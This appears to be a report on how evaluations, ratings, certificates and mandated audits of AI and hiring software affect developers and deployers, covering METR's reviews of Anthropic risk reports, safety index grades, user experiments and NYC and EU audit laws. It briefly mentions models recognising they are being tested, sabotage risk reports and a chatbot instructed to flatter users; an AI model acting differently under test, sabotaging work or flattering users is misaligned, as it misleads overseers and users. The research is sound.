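In the proposed alternative, the evaluator draws a task at random from its collection after the developer has finished the model. The developer has to prepare for every task it thinks the evaluator might hold. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will even work on hazards that the evaluator could not have tested. How well this works depends on the developer's guesses. Let *d* be the share of probability one would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs about the test into the true importance of each task, and let *B* be the largest difference in score that two models could show on any task. The average score on the tasks that matter to society then falls short of the best possible by at most 4*Bd*. Since the shortfall can never exceed *B*, this bound is informative only when *d* is below a quarter.

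A score based on one task is also very noisy. Drawing *k* tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/*k*, but it shows the developer more of the collection each round. Even if the developer starts with accurate beliefs, after *t* rounds the limit on the shortfall is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks in the world. If there are 1,000 tasks and the evaluator draws 20 in every round, the limit exceeds *B* by the seventeenth round and no longer guarantees anything. The evaluator can recover by continually adding new tasks. Truong and colleagues checked the theory with a simulation built on exam questions, but nobody has yet observed how real developers respond to such a scheme. Keeping the tasks secret also doesn't solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

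### When the reviewer asks the questions

A developer can't prepare for a reviewer who reads its argument and asks for evidence the way it can for a fixed test. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a published risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

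METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the risk could still have been 40%. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five, but not to the other eleven, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that the report ignored the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up AI research before automating it completely.

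METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. By 27 April it had written two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct it. METR expected Anthropic to admit that one person had not answered and to restore the word "modest" to the description of the survey question, so it dropped two criticisms from the second review. Its main objection stayed in both. In its May 2026 summary, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the public's months of using the model without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

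The review thus led to small corrections in the account of a model already on sale. METR's larger recommendations, such as more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%, could affect only later surveys. Similarly, in an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed a February draft of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, received a revised text on 3 March and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

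In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that several rounds of revision with METR and an internal review team led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm. They said the work had also "supported changes" to training meant to make the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it was doing. This is the clearest statement from a leading developer that an outside review affected how it trains models. But it is the developer's own statement, it credits the internal reviewers equally, and "supported" may mean that Anthropic already wanted to make the changes.

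In all of these reviews METR worked from confidential material, and much of the correction took place before anything reached the public. Anthropic most likely made the changes because the reviews gave it new information, with the prospect of a critical review as added pressure. Both the information and the pressure depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered the August 2026 report. Developers can also change the standards that outside reviewers hold them to. The same article reports that Anthropic rewrote one of its danger thresholds, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to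 make novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Reviewers who assess only the argument in a risk report might miss such a change.

### Did company grades move?

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about every six months, so successive editions of its index give some evidence of whether poor grades shame companies into improving. In December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest grade, a C+, according to a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter. In July 2026 Anthropic kept its C+ and OpenAI fell to a C. The fall may be tiny, since eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's score as 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3 on the usual American scale. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

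Changes in rank are weak evidence of influence. A company can climb because the ones above it got worse, and its grade depends on the experts who assign it as well as on the company. It was similarly hard to separate the Foundation Model Transparency Index's effect from changes in its method. OpenAI now leads on risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more varied outside testers. This is the kind of result the institute hopes for, but OpenAI could have had other reasons for doing so.

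On other matters the leading companies moved in the opposite direction. Axios reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 every company received a D or an F for its plans to control AI smarter than people, and the following July the reviewers still judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Commercial and political pressures may have influenced the companies much more than the embarrassment of a poor grade.

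Poor grades do not seem to have embarrassed the lowest-ranked companies into answering the institute's survey. Five of eight companies answered it for the December edition, and five of nine did so in July. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* names the four that did not reply as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which include all three companies that failed. Not replying may itself have lowered their grades, because the experts had only public material to go on, but it also suggests that they did not think a better grade was worth the work of filling in a survey. Mistral, which came last on its first appearance, said that the criteria did not suit its way of developing AI. Some criteria may well fit it badly, because it releases models that anyone can download and modify.

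### Sales and share prices

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether a risk finding changed an AI developer's revenue, customer numbers or share price. *Actionable Auditing* comes closest in its stated aim, to investigate the commercial impact of *Gender Shades*, but Raji and Buolamwini measured error rates and what the companies said in public, and did not have sales figures. The claim that developers improve because they fear losing customers is therefore an inference from developers' behavior.

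The effect of a published finding on a company's business is difficult to measure. The usual method is to compare the change in its share price around the announcement with the movement of the whole market. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the institute issued its December 2025 grades. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta did, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI safety grade would have to be very alarming to affect their share prices. Findings also often appear within days of a model's release, when the model itself may be moving the price. Developers' weekly records of which business customers leave or reduce their use would be better evidence, but developers don't publish them.

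Some findings, such as Mythos Preview's hacking scores, may attract customers, so a study that counted every risk finding as bad news would mistake a commercial benefit for a harm. The clearest commercial penalty on record fell on a deployer, the maker of the Kumma bear, and came from its supplier rather than its customers.

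## Do deployers and users choose differently when they see a rating, a certificate or a warning?

A developer has commercial reason to fear a bad finding only if customers who see it would choose differently. Researchers have run experiments on how people react to accuracy scores, certificates and warnings, but most participants were members of the public on online panels. The evidence on deployers comes mainly from interviews and surveys.

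### Choosing among good and poor systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that created a small version of Akerlof's lemons market. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in photographs, approving or rejecting loan applications, and telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and participants learned at once whether it was correct. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

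Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while those with partial disclosure also saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a poor system, but a third of the poor systems scored as high as the good ones, like a model that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people, who faced nine poor systems, had full disclosure, meaning they also saw a rating of each system's training data that revealed all nine.

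The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, which would earn them an average of 16.5 coins per decision. The table gives the average earnings from delegating a decision, calculated from the same figures.

| Poor systems among the ten | Coins from picking any system | Coins from picking one with a high accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
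| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 |

Someone who knew these odds would always delegate when there were three poor systems. With six, they would delegate only if they could see the accuracy scores. With nine, they would delegate only under full disclosure, when picking the one good system earns 27 coins.

Participants delegated less when more systems were poor, but they did not adjust enough. In the groups without full disclosure, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them.

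Seeing the accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but it improved their choice of system. It cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a poor system by about 91% when there were three poor systems, 60% when there were six and 55% when there were nine. Earnings per ten-decision task rose by 36 coins with three poor systems and by 24 with six. The 8-coin rise with nine could be due to chance.

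Under full disclosure, people almost never chose a poor system, and they earned 91 coins more per task than people who saw only names. But they delegated 57.7% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. That cost them 147 coins on average, about a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations. They kept this group small and tested it at only one density of poor systems because in theory nearly everybody would delegate.

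A public score could therefore shift customers from a poor system to a good one without persuading anyone new to use AI. The experiment's conditions favoured scores, though. The scores were honest, free and shown beside each option, and participants knew how often a high score was misleading. Prices and sellers were fixed, so no developer could train its system just to score well. A poor system cost the participant coins but hurt nobody else, so the results don't show whether buyers would avoid a system that harms outsiders.

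### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Users often aren't choosing between products and only see a warning on one they already use. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a preregistered experiment, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Each of 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. In earlier experiments, this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, had made people less willing to repair a conflict.

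Some participants saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of returning to it by 0.15. It also lowered their trust in its performance and their view of its objectivity, each by 0.11. These changes are small. A typical person who saw the warning had about as much moral trust in the chatbot as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who saw none. Adding the sentence about harm produced similar results.

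Neither the flattery warning nor the harm warning reliably changed what people thought about their own conflict. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with the flattery warning and 0.09 with the harm warning. Their intention to apologise or make amends rose by 0.06 and fell by 0.01, respectively. All four changes could be due to chance.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The fall of 0.09 in people's sense of being in the right is close to the fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity, though only the second is statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the harm warning could plausibly have reduced people's sense of being in the right by as much as 0.20, so they could not rule out a useful effect. The evidence is clearer on making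 amends, where the harm warning's plausible benefit is at most 0.09.

The warnings also left participants feeling just as understood and cared for by the chatbot. Flattery may work through that feeling rather than through a belief that the chatbot is objective. If so, publishing a chatbot's flattery rate might lose the developer some trust and return visits without protecting the people who keep using it. The loss of return visits is itself uncertain, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants whether they would come back but did not observe whether they did.

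### Seals of approval and stated trust

Certificates have done no better with the public. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Most were offered a robo-adviser, which is software that invests automatically. Some of them were told nothing about its quality. Some read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified it. Others read that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified for every possible input. Here the proof covered whether the software respected the client's goals and attitude to risk. The remaining participants were offered a certified human adviser.

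Average trust in the robo-adviser, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.16 without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, respectively, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two robo-adviser groups. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of a real effect in the medians, but their test for unevenly distributed data also found no significant difference.

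The investment's outcome mattered far more. The researchers told half of the participants that it had gained 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text they read attributed the result partly to the market, so a lucky return may persuade people more than a proof.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of certificates. The money was imaginary, and the description of the certificate warned that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which few sellers would say. The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, but the experiment did not measure whether they did.

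Changing only the wording of a label also seems to make little difference. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judge three stories about cars that help with route planning, parking and steering. The choice of word made no difference to whom people blamed, how confident they felt or whether they intended to use such a system. Only two of 13 outcomes differed, with people who read "trustworthy" rating the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. One or two differences could appear by chance among 13 comparisons. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the study can't show whether either is better than no label.

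People's stated opinions of certificates are a poor guide to their choices. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, yet the certificate in their own experiment changed almost nothing. Erlei and colleagues' participants, who had real money at stake, used the accuracy scores well. One likely reason for the difference is that the scores let people compare ten options at the moment of choice and benefit immediately, whereas the certificate was on the only adviser available, so people had nothing to compare. This explanation fits studies cited by Erlei and colleagues, in which customers moved towards restaurants with better hygiene grades once the grades were prominently displayed.

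### What professional buyers look at

Tausch and colleagues suspect that professional buyers would value a formal proof more than the public does. These buyers may have expert colleagues, purchasing rules to follow and a legal duty to be careful. But these rules don't guarantee that buyers get useful information.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies in the United States, offers its members a form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions for companies that want to sell them AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".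 Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and most revealed little about their training data.

Vendors told the researchers that they used the form to attract customers and feared competitors would get technical details through public-records laws. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. The agencies often lacked the expertise to judge a detailed answer. One city finance specialist cared only about how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked.

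The agencies Kuehnert and colleagues studied often relied on certificates for general good practice, such as ISO standards and SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. A vendor can hold these while selling a tool that is inaccurate or biased. The researchers found no comparable certificate for a model's behaviour or bias, so agencies depended on what vendors chose to disclose and had to judge the product themselves when vendors disclosed little. These agencies had all joined or shown interest in a coalition on AI, and others may check less. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) notes that AI can also enter public institutions through cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations that never trigger a review.

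In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), 16 practitioners, mostly from German companies and public services, looked at prototype labels for AI models based on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Each label combined an overall score with colour-coded symbols for accuracy, robustness, energy use and speed. Practitioners liked being able to compare models quickly, but some misread the labels. One took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely made things up, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

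The labels also changed what practitioners talked about. The interviewees had discussed performance mostly in terms of accuracy, but after seeing the labels they mentioned energy use as often. An evaluator that decides what goes on a label therefore also steers buyers' attention, and may steer it away from whatever the label omits. Nearly half of the interviewees worried that a certifier might be biased, and one said he would rather test models himself. Fischer and colleagues recruited volunteers who were interested in AI labels, and Fischer had helped to propose the labels, so the enthusiasm they found is probably above average.

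### Liability, insurance and the cost of switching

A deployer also has to consider who will pay if the system fails. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies as spending more on checking their AI agents when they would bear more of the losses and when they run more agents, and spending close to the minimum when they would bear almost none of the losses. On this theory, a bank that expects fines would study an evaluator's report that a company expecting none would ignore.

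*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certificates, also concedes that they may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough, and proposes tying them to procurement rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate already comes with free insurance for small organisations. The law can also require an assessment outright, as New York City does for some hiring software. Buyers in these situations have a reason to want the certificate even if they never read the report, but they have less reason to care how strict the certifier was.

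A deployer that does read the report may still find switching too expensive. The best recent data on what deployers use come from American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 81% of which used AI. The strongest predictors of adoption were belonging to a larger hospital group and using Epic, the leading electronic record system. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, which estimates, for example, a patient's risk of deterioration. The difference was similar for generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes.

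In one survey, 77% of hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients used only tools from their record-system supplier. Even if a rival's tool had a better rating, the hospital would have to connect it to its records and change how staff work. Ratings may matter more for tools that are less closely tied to the records. Among hospitals that used AI to help read medical images, 73% relied only on sources other than their record-system supplier. The survey can't separate the difficulty of switching from the possibility that tools from suppliers such as Epic are better or easier to use. It also didn't record whether published evaluations influenced the purchases.

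### Does a certificate replace the deployer's own tests?

A certificate can lead a deployer to test less, which can be sensible for the deployer but worse for everyone else. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cost its deployer 500. A test that costs 30 catches 80% of such flaws. It saves an expected 40, so the deployer runs it, and the chance of an undetected flaw falls to 2%. Now suppose an honest certifier admits only tools with a 5% chance of a flaw. The same test would save only 20, so the deployer skips it, and the chance of an undetected flaw is 5% instead of 2%.

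The certificate has more than doubled the risk in use, yet the deployer's expected cost, including any testing, falls from 40 to 25. If the flaw would also cost outsiders 1,000, their expected loss rises from 20 to 50, so the total cost to everyone rises from 60 to 75. Liability can reverse this if the deployer has to pay for the outsiders' losses too. Testing even a certified tool would then cut the deployer's expected losses by 60, so it would run the test. The risk would fall to 1% and the total cost would be 45.

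There is no good evidence on how often deployers behave like this. Hospitals are the nearest case, because a predictive tool that works elsewhere may fail on their own patients. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 65.6% had tested most or all of their tools for accuracy on their own data, 52.9% had done so for bias, and 53.3% monitored most or all of their tools after introducing them. About a third did none of these things for most of their tools.

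Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported on an earlier study, which found that hospitals that built their own tools were more likely to test them than hospitals that used tools from their record-system supplier. Some hospitals may have trusted the supplier to do the testing. But a hospital needs data specialists to build a tool, and they can also test it. Richer hospitals also tested more. The study did not compare hospitals with and without certified tools, so it only indirectly supports the idea that outside assurance replaces a buyer's own checks.

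Hospitals have bought more AI, and testing has become more common. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share of hospitals using machine learning that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital may count a brief check as a test.

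The agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed used certificates as a quick check on a vendor's basic organisational practices. This doesn't show that certificates replaced tests of the AI itself, because some agencies may have lacked the resources to run those tests anyway. Relying on any certificate is risky if weak vendors are the most eager to get one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites Benjamin Edelman's 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, so buyers who took the certificate as a reason to check less would have been less careful with the less trustworthy group.

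## What happened where the law required audits with published results?

Developers and deployers that expect a bad result can usually turn an evaluator away or keep its report private. Two laws are meant to remove that choice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly audits of how well they follow its rules, some of which concern the algorithms that choose what users see.

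### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to deployers, the employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and places no duty on the developers that sell it. An employer must hire an independent auditor before first using the software and again every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the developer and no past role in making or using the software. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains that the city does not approve auditors. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

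The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software passes members of different groups. Suppose it passes 80 of 200 men (40%) and 28 of 100 women (28%). The women's impact ratio is 28 divided by 40, or 0.70. The law requires a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

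US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 must publish it but can keep using the software unchanged. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's guidance confirms this. Any pressure to improve has to come from applicants, bad publicity or lawsuits under other laws.

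### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, in a city with thousands of employers. Five came from developers, which had no duty to publish.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports a more systematic search, in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes looking for each employer's audit. They found that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

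The roughly 95% of these employers without a published audit may not all have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. An employer that ranks applicants by score may therefore need an audit, while one that uses the same software as one factor among several does not. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer without a published audit may also use no such software, may not have heard of the law, or may have put the report where researchers couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

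They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Those who knew how the law came about said developers and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. Campaigners had warned during the public consultation that the wording would let employers declare themselves exempt. The result resembles Dye's account of why silence can be safe, because a candidate cannot tell an employer with a bad result from one that has nothing to report.

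### Which results reach the public

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told the researchers that, in their experience, many and perhaps most hiring tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer published ratios below 0.8 for two groups and then took the report down. It may have done so because it stopped using the software, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

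Withholding a bad result can cost an employer less than publishing it. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.70 adds a 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $50,000. The largest fine for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so withholding costs less unless the chance of that fine is above about 9%. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the city when they published. The employer can also avoid both costs by dropping the software, or by giving its scores a little less weight and claiming exemption. Two later changes affected the legal risk of publishing. In April 2025 President Trump lowered it by telling federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, and in December New York State raised it by writing the right to bring such claims into its own law.

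This kind of selection can make published results look much better than actual practice. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers with covered software, 60 have a ratio below 0.8. If 6 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40 publish their audits, only 23% of the 26 published audits show a ratio below 0.8.

A larger collection suggests that some employers do publish unfavorable results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain a low one. The evidence for selective publication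 therefore comes more from what auditors said than from the ratios.

### What the published ratios leave out

Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The researchers recalculated each ratio under the extreme assumption that every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question and had failed. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8, compared with 28% if those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

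About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some the auditor had generated the scores at random, so the results can't reveal anything about the software. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Another said it would be easy to pick the records that gave the best results, though he and other auditors said they would never do so.

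The choice of cut-off can also change the ratios considerably, even when the ratings stay the same. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 also counted, white applicants did better, and if a 3 counted too, the groups were nearly equal. These differences were imprecisely estimated.

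Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that the law doesn't specify where or when an employer must have collected its data. They want regulators to re-examine a small sample of audited systems in full, so that clients who supply misleading data risk being caught. This proposal would burden the clients of their own company, which sells software for these audits.

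### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 had published something, so neither check could catch employers that had published nothing.

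The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law.

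Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025, but that may change. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and in September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists.

### Europe's platform audits

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines must be audited, from among those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each chooses and pays its own auditor. It cannot keep the same one for more than ten years in a row (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The auditor judges compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable,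 and the platform must publish a response that either adopts them or explains why not. Platforms can remove confidential material from what they publish.

Almost every platform has failed its audit overall. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts negative opinions for 18 of the 19 services audited in 2024, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the 2025 round, 19 of 21 published audits were negative, and two services that should have published, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not. These overall opinions are of little use for comparison because a single failed duty makes the opinion negative. Opinions on individual duties are much better. KPMG (2026), which audits several platforms, reports that positive ones rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, or they may have learned what paperwork auditors want to see.

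*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes long-standing calls for someone to verify the data that platforms publish about themselves. Critics doubt that the Digital Services Act audits do this well. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all of the first-round audits, and many auditors already had business relationships with the platforms. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines four of the audits, concludes that auditors used inconsistent approaches and lacked methods for assessing complex algorithms.

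The audits produced their weakest results on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, which platforms must assess and reduce. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that first-round auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Most opinions were positive, and only X received any negative ones. Auditors declined to give an opinion on four providers that the Commission was investigating over these duties, so readers learned little about systemic risks at some of the platforms that regulators most suspected.

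### Incentives under the two laws

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an audit is due | The employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor measures | Impact ratios, by a set formula | Compliance with many broad duties, partly against the platform's own benchmarks |
| What a bad result requires | Publication | Publication and a response to the recommendations |
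| Largest fine | $1,500 a day for each violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

New York City gave auditors a precise formula but let employers leave the scheme, and the employers with the worst results have the most reason to leave. The city therefore cannot tell whether discrimination has fallen. Some employers gave up the software, and several auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to look harder at their use of AI. It is unclear whether applicants benefit when employers drop the software, because nobody has to publish an impact ratio for the human recruiters who replace it. Connecticut has since passed a law on hiring software that takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices to candidates instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

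Few platforms have escaped the European audits, so a platform that wants a good result has to influence what counts as compliance. Official criteria make this harder. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

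The first negative rating had not changed Pornhub's policy. Fines might, but the Commission has been slow to impose them. In December 2025 it issued its first under the Act, fining X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and failing to keep a working archive of advertisements. Alaphilippe writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the case took two years and drew on X's internal documents and on evidence from campaign groups. Alaphilippe works for one such group, EU DisinfoLab.

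## Which disclosure rules make society better off?

New York City and the European Union both require companies to publish audits. A disclosure rule can produce many reports and still do harm, for instance if developers respond by testing less. Economists judge such rules by welfare, which is total benefits minus total costs to everyone affected, including outsiders.

Lawmakers have four basic options. Under voluntary disclosure, developers choose what to publish. Mandatory disclosure requires a developer to publish the risks it knows about but not to look for more. A duty to test and disclose requires it to look for risks as well. A pass/fail certificate shows the public only whether a system has met a set standard. The best choice depends mostly on who bears the harm, what the tests cost and whether a developer can respond by giving up.

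### An exact score or a pass mark

Suppose a developer chooses its model's safety level, *s*. This prevents harm worth 100*s*, 60*s* of it to the buyer and 40*s* to outsiders, and costs the developer 100*s*². Welfare is therefore 100*s* − 100*s*², which reaches its maximum of 25 when *s* is 0.5.

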